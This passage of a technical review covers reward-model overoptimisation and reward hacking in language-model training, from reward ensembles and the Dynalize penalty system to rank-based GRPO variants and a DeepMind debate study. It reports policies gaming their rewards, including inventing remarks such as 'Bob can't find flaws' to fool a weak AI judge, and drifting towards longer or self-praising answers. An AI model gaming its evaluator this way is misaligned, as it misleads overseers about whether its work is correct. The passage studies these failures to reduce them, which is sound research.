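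Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so each reward model's scores can be shifted by a different constant, which makes the lowest or middle score across several models meaningless. To fix this, they first added a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

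In one study, researchers pretrained five language models of each size from scratch, using different random seeds, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked different best responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on their mistakes.

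Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. In summarising Reddit posts with best-of-n sampling, the average single reward model produced summaries that beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with varied pretraining reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning runs.

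Even the varied ensembles failed when their members shared a bias:

- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post.
- In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

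These are practical examples of the third row of the table. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to score borderline cases differently but often extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, which is where optimisation pushes the policy.

### What followed the first ensembles

Much of the later work reduces the computing power that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including averaging the parameters of several reward models and routing each response to specialised parts of a larger one. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing components makes shared errors more likely.

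Another approach is to score several qualities separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested earlier fixes on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. One fix, which separates length from quality, held up in best-of-n sampling but failed in reinforcement learning. Another, which also trains the reward model to generate text, had the opposite results. Zhang and colleagues then trained one network both to predict preferences and to score attributes such as correctness and verbosity. It achieved better gold scores than the earlier fixes in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, again with a model as the gold standard.

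A reward can also include explicit rules. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, had a reasoning model explain the preferences in 256 comparisons, extract rules from its explanations and merge the duplicates. During training, a judge checked each answer against the rules, and the share it satisfied became an extra reward. The resulting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4's answers, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline without the rules. It also showed less reward hacking over two passes through the training prompts. But the rules come from the preference data, so they may not cover a habit that develops only later in training.

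### Habits that spread through training

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues presented Dynalize, the system from the counselling and story-writing examples above, which writes its rules during training. Their baseline runs show that overoptimisation still affects recent models. In these runs, they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model that had already been post-trained, with a separate reward model for each task. The counselling reward model was fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story-writing one, which is public, was fitted to readers' preferences.

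In the story run, as in the counselling run, the reward model score kept rising while the score on the run's benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100.

Most of the habits were less obvious than opening with "Okay" or writing "galactic" into every story. In counselling conversations, the policy began writing longer replies, asking several questions at once and ending with a list of options for the patient. In one test conversation, a patient mentioned meeting his wife after her dentist appointment and having ice cream together. The trained policy took this for the couple's first date, asked what she had been like, and then asked whether he would rather discuss his family or something else. MindEval scores conversations from 1 to 6 on several criteria. The score for natural, unformulaic replies fell the most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52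 over the last 50 steps.

Habits also spread to text that the reward model did not score. The policy writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The reasoning shapes the story that follows, so training can reinforce habits in the reasoning. This matters because researchers read the reasoning to check what a model is doing.

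### Penalties written during training

Dynalize updates the penalties that it subtracts from the reward model's score in a repeating cycle:

1. Every five steps, the system samples 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 prompts. It labels each one as above or below its group's average reward model score.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads the rollouts, their scores and the current list. It looks for flaws in the above-average rollouts, because training already discourages the others.
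3. The model writes a short title and a description that a judge can check on a single response. The system keeps a proposal only if the flaw appears under at least two prompts.
4. A further check discards proposals that overlap with an existing penalty, since duplicates would charge the policy twice for the same habit. Each cycle adds at most one penalty.
5. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judges every new rollout against the whole list. Each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
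6. The system retires a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it, and can bring it back later.

The proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. One, added at step 47, covers conversational filler such as "Okay, so". Others cover stacked questions, unrequested explanations of brain science and overuse of dashes. The story run produced 15, including one for "overblown cosmic-scale power creep".

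Rare habits usually disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, and the system then retired the penalty. The most common habits fell sharply but continued at a low rate, so their penalties stayed on the list. By the end of the counselling run without penalties, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

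Those counts come from the same judge that applied the penalties, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

| Run | Peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Final | Reward model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

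Dynalize did better than the ordinary run on both benchmarks despite scoring lower on the reward model. If developers stopped the ordinary run at its best checkpoint, Dynalize's final lead would shrink from 0.43 to 0.11 for counselling and from 5.7 points to 1.6 for stories. Dynalize's higher peak scores still suggest that it does more than early stopping can. Finding the best checkpoint also requires a benchmark that developers trust, and many open-ended tasks don't have one.

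Baldo and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations would expose the habits. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could in principle give repetitive replies lower scores. MindEval scores still rose and then fell without penalties, and stayed high with them. The two counselling runs with Dynalize produced some of the same penalties, including one for stacked questions.

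### Retraining the reward model

Developers can try to correct a flawed reward model by dividing training into stages and fitting a new reward model at each one. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that using k stages raises the final gold score by β d log k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. This result assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each stage add up, and the researchers expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

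*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model once, using the habits Dynalize had found. For each prompt, they took a reply that triggered no penalties and that the old reward model scored in its top quarter. They paired it with a reply that triggered at least one penalty and marked the first as preferred. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

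When a policy was trained on the new reward model alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Most of the penalties Dynalize wrote with the new reward model differed from the first set. Correcting the known faults had evidently left others for the policy to exploit. The reward model's test accuracy did not reveal these remaining faults, as it was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after.

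The way they built the pairs may partly explain this. Every preferred reply had a high score from the old reward model, so any bias not yet on the list was probably common among the preferred replies, and the new model could learn it again. Fresh judgements from psychologists would have tested retraining more strongly, but would have cost much more.

Results from adversarial training are more encouraging. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find responses that a reward model overrates, then added them to its training data. This made the reward models harder to exploit and produced better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a reward model given strong adversarial training predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, yet policies trained with it won more comparisons judged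 by an AI. So the flat accuracy in the counselling experiment does not show that retraining achieved nothing; the renewed fall in MindEval is stronger evidence of that.

The results are compatible, because the adversarial studies report less exploitation and Baldo and colleagues report that it continued. None of the studies shows that a reward model can be corrected once and then safely optimised indefinitely.

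### Where the evidence for Dynalize is thin

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on only two tasks, each with similar prompts throughout training. They ran the multi-turn and retraining experiments only on counselling. The counselling conversations are private and their reward model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the counselling experiments.

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, served as the main judge for both benchmarks, and played the patients in MindEval. A policy that avoids what GLM 5.2 penalises might therefore score well with GLM 5.2 as judge without being better for patients or readers. For counselling, two other models rescored the conversations and also scored Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points over the last 50 steps, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. No other model rescored the stories. Human ratings would not easily settle the question either, since Baldo and colleagues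 cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating model replies, even with a shared scoring guide.

Dynalize has to wait for a habit to appear, and it ignores one that shows up under only one of the sampled prompts. Before the real training run, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit the reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. During the run, the auditor cuts the reward of suspect responses. This could catch a habit on its first appearance if the exploits used to train the auditor resemble the ones the policy later finds.

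## Ranking a model's answers against one another

The reward models above mostly scored one response at a time. GRPO compares these scores within a group, and its original formula divides each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation (sd), which measures how widely the scores vary:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / sd(r₁, …, rₙ).

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores keeps updates about the same size on every prompt, even if a reward model's scores vary more on some prompts than on others. Several research groups have argued that this division also encourages gaming, or that policies should learn from the order of the answers instead of their scores. Their methods usually beat GRPO on benchmarks, but much of the gain seems to come from better evaluators, and ranking doesn't remove an evaluator's biases.

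### Dividing by the group's spread

Two groups of four answers show the effect of the division.

| Scores | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | −0.0015, −0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

A gap of 0.001 in the second group has the same effect on the policy as a gap of 1 in the first.

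If the small gaps are random noise, the division makes training less efficient, but the errors tend to cancel out over many groups, whereas a consistent bias does not. Suppose a reward model gives dark images an extra 0.001, and a group contains two dark and two bright images of equal quality. The scores are 0.701, 0.701, 0.700 and 0.700, so the division gives the dark images an advantage of +1 and the bright ones −1. Without it, the advantages would be ±0.0005. Small biases therefore have the most influence on prompts where the answers are otherwise about equally good.

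Such prompts probably become more common as training proceeds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, describe judges that score nearly every answer in a group between 0.8 and 0.9 once the policy has improved. When the researchers had the judge repeatedly score the same answers to one example query, its scores for a single answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers.

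### Win rates in place of scores

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the inflated differences "illusory advantages" and say they cause reward hacking in image generation. They used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on scores from two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its problems appeared earlier, which fits the explanation, but two reward models can differ in many other ways.

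Pref-GRPO has a model compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward:

wᵢ = (number of images that image i beats) / (n − 1).

It then standardises the win rates with the same formula as before. If the comparisons put four images in a strict order, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Win rates are more spread out than scores, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is why they help, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Ranking therefore can't stop trivial gaps from producing large advantages. It could still help if a model that sees two similar images side by side orders them more accurately than separate scores do.

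An experiment in the same paper separates the two effects. In one run, the researchers kept UnifiedReward as the evaluator but converted its scores into win rates. In the full method, a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared the images directly.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
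| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparison | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench and GenEval test whether an image contains what the prompt describes, and the last two columns are automatic image ratings. Converting scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call this change the key stabilising factor, because images from the run with win rates showed much less of the dark style.

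The evidence of gaming is stronger for the HPSv2 run than for the UnifiedReward run. The HPSv2 run ended below the original model on three outside tests of prompt-following, including UniGenBench, where it scored 58.77. The UnifiedReward run improved on every measure in the table, and the evidence that the policy gamed this reward comes from example images. UniGenBench can't confirm or rule out this gaming because it checks the content of images, not whether they are too dark. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 content checks.

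Comparing every pair in a group of n images takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight images. With eight images, computing the rewards this way took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for scoring each image separately. With 16 images, pairwise comparison took 22 seconds and separate scoring took 5.

### Keeping only the order

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, or GOPO, needs no extra comparisons. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, sort the scores that a reward model has already produced and give the answers evenly spaced advantages. If k is an answer's rank, with 1 for the best, then

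A = 2 − 4(k − 1)/(n − 1).

Four answers ranked from best to worst get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, however far apart their scores are. The argument for using ranks is that reward models learn from comparisons, so they may put answers in the right order but give inaccurate scores for how much better one is than another.

GOPO differs most from ordinary GRPO when one score is far from the others.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
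|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | −0.62 | −2 |
| 0.701 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 0.702 | −0.53 | +0.67 |
| 0.750 | +1.73 | +2 |

If the reward model has overrated the last answer, GOPO limits the effect of the error, because it treats a score of 0.750 the same as it would 0.703. But it also turns the gap between 0.701 and 0.702 into a difference of 1.33, compared with 0.05 under GRPO. Wang and colleagues' objection to illusory advantages therefore applies more strongly to ranks than to standardised scores in a group like this one. If only the last answer is good, GOPO also reinforces a bad answer that GRPO would discourage.

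Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, chat and follow instructions. They used GPT-5 to compare the outputs of models trained with GOPO and GRPO for equal numbers of steps. For the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the step and the sampling settings. It also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in roughly half as many steps.

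Part of that speed comes from larger updates. With eight answers, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moves the policy away from the reference model faster. After the same number of steps, the two methods have therefore reached different KL divergences. The held-out reward also comes from the reward model used in training, so a faster rise could reflect better answers or faster gaming. GPT-5's verdicts and a benchmark of program-checked instructions, on which GOPO also did better, measure quality independently of that reward model, but they don't measure gaming separately.

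### A model that ranks several answers at once

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, trained a model to read four answers together and output their order. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), splits a group of eight into two sets of four, so it needs only two ranking calls. For open-ended tasks, an answer with rank k out of R ranks earns

(R − k)/(R − 1),

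which runs from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. For tasks with an answer key, the reward is

s + 0.1 × tanh(R/k − 1),

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function tanh is 0 at zero and levels off at 1, so the bonus for rank never outweighs correctness.

The bonus is meant to get some use out of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which teach the policy nothing under ordinary GRPO. In Niu and colleagues' GRPO run, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. (GRPO can also neglect correct answers that the policy rarely produces, a problem that comes up again in the section on mathematical reasoning.)

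But the bonus can again reward the least bad of several wrong answers. In a group of eight wrong answers ranked from 1 to 8, the top four earn more than the average bonus, so GRPO would reinforce them. RLRR prevents this by capping a wrong answer's advantage at +0.001. It also keeps a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then discourages the worst ones without noticeably reinforcing the best. These limits restore an absolute standard, but they can be applied only where an answer key exists.

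A policy with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 55.4% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks when trained with RLRR, compared with 53.4% when trained with GRPO. On two sets of logic puzzles, average accuracy was 24.8% with RLRR and 12.5% with GRPO. These benchmarks compare the final answer with a known solution, so they independently test the answer but not the reasoning.

Niu and colleagues also tried converting ordinary reward model scores into ranks on writing tasks. This raised the WritingBench score by 0.8 points with one reward model and 1.6 with another, and the higher of the two resulting scores was 74.7. With their own ranking model, the score reached 81.3. As with Pref-GRPO, changing the evaluator mattered much more than changing from scores to ranks. Another language model graded the writing, so the 81.3 could partly reflect preferences that the grader shares with the ranking model.

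### Knockout contests

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation when the answers are long reports. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses knockout tournaments instead. The policy writes eight reports on one question, and the system pairs them at random. A judge picks the better report in each pair, using a list of criteria that GPT-4o wrote for the question. Each winner gets a point and goes on to the next round. A tournament takes seven judge calls, and the system repeats it M times with new pairings.

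Repetition matters because the draw is random. The second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round, in which case it scores nothing in that contest. If s is a report's total number of points, its reward is

(s − lowest total)/(highest total − lowest total),

plus 1 if the report has the required format. GRPO then standardises these rewards as usual.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, could search the web and read pages. Its score on Deep Research Bench started at 32.1, and its later scores varied.

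| Training reward | Judge calls per question | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge score per report, GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| The same, without the division (Dr. GRPO) | 8 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Win rate over every pair | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout, M = 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Knockout, M = 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout, M = 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The best knockout setting scored 55.1. It had the judge pick two winners from each set of four and repeated the contest eight times. The strongest alternative, GDPO, standardises the score for each criterion separately and scored 50.7. But the best knockout setting was chosen from ten by looking at the test results, and the ten averaged 51.8. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the ranking of the settings changed between the two checkpoints.

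Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and this test, so the benchmark is weak evidence about gaming. The GRPO run that used one score per report fell back to its starting level, which might be due to gaming or just unstable training.

If the main problem were illusory advantages from dividing by the spread, Dr. GRPO should help, because it removes the division. When the judge gave one overall score, Dr. GRPO did worse at step 600 but better at step 1,100. When the judge scored each criterion, it did worse at both checkpoints. This limited evidence suggests that Yang and colleagues' gains came mostly from having the judge compare reports directly.

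Zhang and colleagues use seeding to make an answer's rank depend less on which opponents it happens to draw. The policy produces one of the eight answers, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge compares the other seven with the anchor, and the results set the pairings for a knockout in which the strongest answer faces the weakest in the first round. An answer that finishes with rank k out of n, counting from 0 for the winner, receives a reward of 1 − k/(n − 1), which GRPO then standardises.

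The judge reads each pair in both orders and adds up the scores, because language models often favour the answer in a particular position. The researchers tested five kinds of contest on travel-planning tasks by comparing the trained policies' answers with reference answers from stronger models. A policy with no reinforcement learning won 16.4% of these comparisons.

| Contest | Pairs compared for eight answers | Average win rate |
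|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did nearly as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached 41.8% and GRPO reached 16.4%. On research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3% and GRPO won 25.2%. These gaps don't measure the effect of ranking alone, because ArenaRL's judge received the reasoning and tool use as well as the answer, while GRPO's judge received only the answer. The research figures also count only valid outputs, which GRPO produced on 17% of tasks and ArenaRL on 99%. Two proprietary language models judged the tests, so any reduction in gaming is an inference from their verdicts.

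### A comparer that always picks the longest answer

Suppose a judge compares four answers to a prompt and always prefers the longer one, even though the answers' true quality, scored out of 10, falls as they get longer.

| Length | True quality | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 9 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 300 words | 7 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 400 words | 6 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| 500 words | 4 | 1 | +1.34 |

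The update reinforces the worst answer most and discourages the best one most. If the policy then writes answers of 500 to 800 words, the longest again gets +1.34. A reward model that scored length directly might stop increasing the score beyond some length, and without the division this would weaken the push towards longer answers. With ranks, the push stays at full strength as long as the judge keeps preferring the longer answer.

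None of the safeguards in these contests would correct the bias:

- Reading each pair in both orders removes a preference for the first or second position, but the longer answer still wins both times.
- Repeating a knockout gives the longest answer three points in every contest, so the result looks more certain without being more accurate.
- Seeding also favours long answers, because the judge applies the same preference when it compares them with the anchor.

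Wang and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO with 10% of the comparisons flipped at random, and its UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random flips would change the average win rates in the table to 0.1, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.9 without changing their order. A consistent preference for length can change the order, so robustness to random errors does not protect against it.

Length can determine the advantages even when a judge's bias is less extreme. Suppose a judge scores quality accurately but adds 0.01 points per 100 words. It would order the four answers above correctly. But if all four had a quality of 7, their scores would run from 7.02 to 7.05, and converting them to win rates would give the same advantages as in the table. Without ranks or the division, the longest answer's advantage would be only 0.015.

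RLRR discourages long answers with an explicit rule. It sorts correct answers into length bands, puts the shorter bands first, and uses the ranking model only within a band. Removing the rule made answers about 5% longer and hardly changed accuracy. But someone has to identify a bias before writing a rule against it. Comparing answers directly can also speed up gaming, as it did in an experiment covered in the next section, where a weak AI judge chose between pairs of answers.

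Ranking can also still reward the least bad answer when all the answers are poor. Scores make it possible to set a minimum score, as Garg and colleagues do, but a rank does not show whether the best of eight answers is acceptable.

Rank-based rewards also hide the kind of growing gap between reward and benchmark score that revealed the gaming in the counselling run. Without ties, the win rates in a group always average one half, however good or bad the answers are. Yang and colleagues therefore use their tournament rewards only to check that the computation is working, and they measure progress with a benchmark.

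### Preferences that form a cycle

Ranking requires the comparisons to fit into an order, and sometimes they don't. Suppose a judge compares answers two at a time and picks whichever is better on at least two of three criteria, and three answers rank as follows on those criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Depth | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

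Answer A beats answer B on accuracy and clarity, B beats answer C on accuracy and depth, and C beats A on depth and clarity. These results can't be represented by giving each answer a single score, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula must therefore get at least one comparison wrong or give all three the same score.

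Win rates also treat A, B and C as equal, since each wins one of its two comparisons. In a knockout, the winner depends on the draw. If a fourth answer, D, loses to all the others, then whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins the contest.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can also keep a policy changing without improving it. In a group of one A, two Bs and one C, with a tie counted as half a win, A has a win rate of 2/3, each B has 1/2 and C has 1/3. Training then makes answers like A more common. Once A is common, C has the highest win rate, and once C is common, B does.

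Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, it gives each answer a direction θ on a circle instead of a score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sin(θ_A − θ_B)).

If A, B and C lie at 240, 120 and 0 degrees on a circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of about 0.70. The version used in training has three such circles, which can represent different aspects of quality and are weighted according to the prompt. For each circle, the method averages each answer's results against the rest of its group and standardises the averages to get advantages. It then adds up each answer's three weighted advantages. In a perfect cycle, every answer still averages to zero, so the model represents the cycle without identifying a best answer. Standardising each circle separately can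 also turn trivial differences into large advantages, as it does with ordinary scores.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size won 41.9% and produced longer answers. The ability to represent cycles doesn't seem to explain this result. Under two older training methods, policies trained with the same kind of preference model wrote longer answers and had lower length-corrected win rates than policies trained with Bradley-Terry reward models.

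The method also includes a monitor to detect gaming of a single aspect of quality. If the differences between answers become concentrated on one circle, the monitor lowers that circle's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues prove that a policy that improves on one circle and gets worse on the others receives a smaller total advantage if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. A policy that exploits one circle without getting worse on the others would still receive a larger total advantage.

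## Pairwise choice and debate before a weak AI judge

Most of the ranking methods above were meant for tasks without an answer key, so the tests for gaming relied on another model's verdicts. Math problems have known answers, which researchers can hide from the judge during training and use afterwards to count how often the policy fooled the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge's verdicts supply the reward. The judge read one solution, chose between two, or read one solution followed by a critic's objections. Gaming developed faster when the judge chose between two solutions. Adding a critic slowed gaming, but only once the researchers had limited the length of the critiques.

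### A judge without the answers

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. It read each solution eight times, each time deciding whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts.

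The judge model solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted a judge weaker than the policy because they think developers may use one generation of models to supervise the training of a more capable one.

To measure gaming, they compared the verdicts with the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

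MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. Perfect verdicts give 1, and verdicts unrelated to correctness give 0. In this invented example, the policy gets 70 of 100 problems right at both points in training.

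| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The reward rises because the judge now accepts almost everything. The judge's plain accuracy would fall only from 84% to 71%, since most solutions are correct. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. But a lower MCC alone does not prove gaming, because a better policy's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

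When each verdict covered one solution, there was strong evidence of gaming. The reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The policy learned to invent remarks by the judge or by "Bob", a critic mentioned in its prompt but not included in this version of the training. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such remarks. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

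In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 has already been typed. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive later. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128. The judge accepted this solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws".

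### Choosing between two solutions

In the pairwise version, the judge saw two solutions from different rollouts and picked the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. Kenton and colleagues hoped that seeing a correct solution alongside a wrong one would make the judge harder to fool, but the policy gamed this reward faster than it gamed the single-solution reward.

The proposed explanation is that comparison trains the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, without helping the judge recognise correct solutions. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. If the policy is right 70% of the time, then on average at most 42% of pairs on the same problem will contain one right and one wrong solution. In the other pairs, both solutions are right or both are wrong, so the judge has to pick a winner on some other basis. A judge that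 scored the solutions separately could give both the same reward, which would not push the policy towards either.

Kenton and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They used the full set of problems without holding any out, so the results do not show how the policy would do on new ones. They trained a single-solution baseline on the same problems and gave it seven votes instead of eight, to match the number of judgements. They did not study in detail what the pairwise policy had learned.

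The result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that win rates reduced gaming in image generation. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) makes a similar claim to theirs about generated videos of unusual driving scenes, such as a car rolling over. A model that compared two samples predicted preferences more accurately than one that scored each separately. Using the comparison model as the reward also improved the shapes and lighting of the generated vehicles, whereas separate scoring sometimes led to artefacts from reward gaming.

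But these studies differ from DeepMind's in ways that could explain the disagreement:

- A distorted car is visible when two images are side by side. A wrong step in a proof may not be, unless the judge can solve the problem.
- The visual studies used evaluators trained to predict preferences. DeepMind used a general-purpose model weaker than the policy.
- The visual studies inferred gaming mainly from how example images looked. DeepMind had the correct answers.

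Pairwise judging may therefore help when it makes the relevant difference easier to see. DeepMind's experiment has the most objective measure of the three, but its design is preliminary, so it is weak evidence against pairwise rewards in general.

A pairwise evaluator can also miss gaming when it is used only for testing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with an artificial bonus for praising its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that the evaluator favored the gamed style. In a similar run on medical questions, however, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard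 score from 10.6 to 8.5.

### Debate as a contest

In DeepMind's other approach, the solver writes a solution, an opposing critic writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the solver's answer is correct. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. If the solver gets six of eight votes, for example, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

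Sabotage is a side effect in the economists' tournaments, but here the critic's only task is to lower the solver's result. This helps training only if wrong solutions are easier to attack than correct ones, as some hypothetical acceptance rates illustrate.

| | Correct solution accepted | Wrong solution accepted | Solver's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 70% | 0.25 |
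| Critic that finds real errors | 85% | 30% | 0.55 |
| Critic that wins whatever the solution | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |

A good critic more than doubles the solver's reward for being right, even though the solver earns less overall. The critic in the last row earns the most but gives the solver little incentive to be correct.

One model plays both roles, with different prompts, and each role gets about half of each training batch. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first response matters after training, so they accept that the critic may lie as long as its attacks make the solver more reliable.

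Debate kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer than single-solution judging did. Accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads one solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads a solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

The unrounded figures are 72.63%, 74.74% and 77.30%. Training on true answers therefore has a lead of 4.67 points over single-solution judging, and debate recovers

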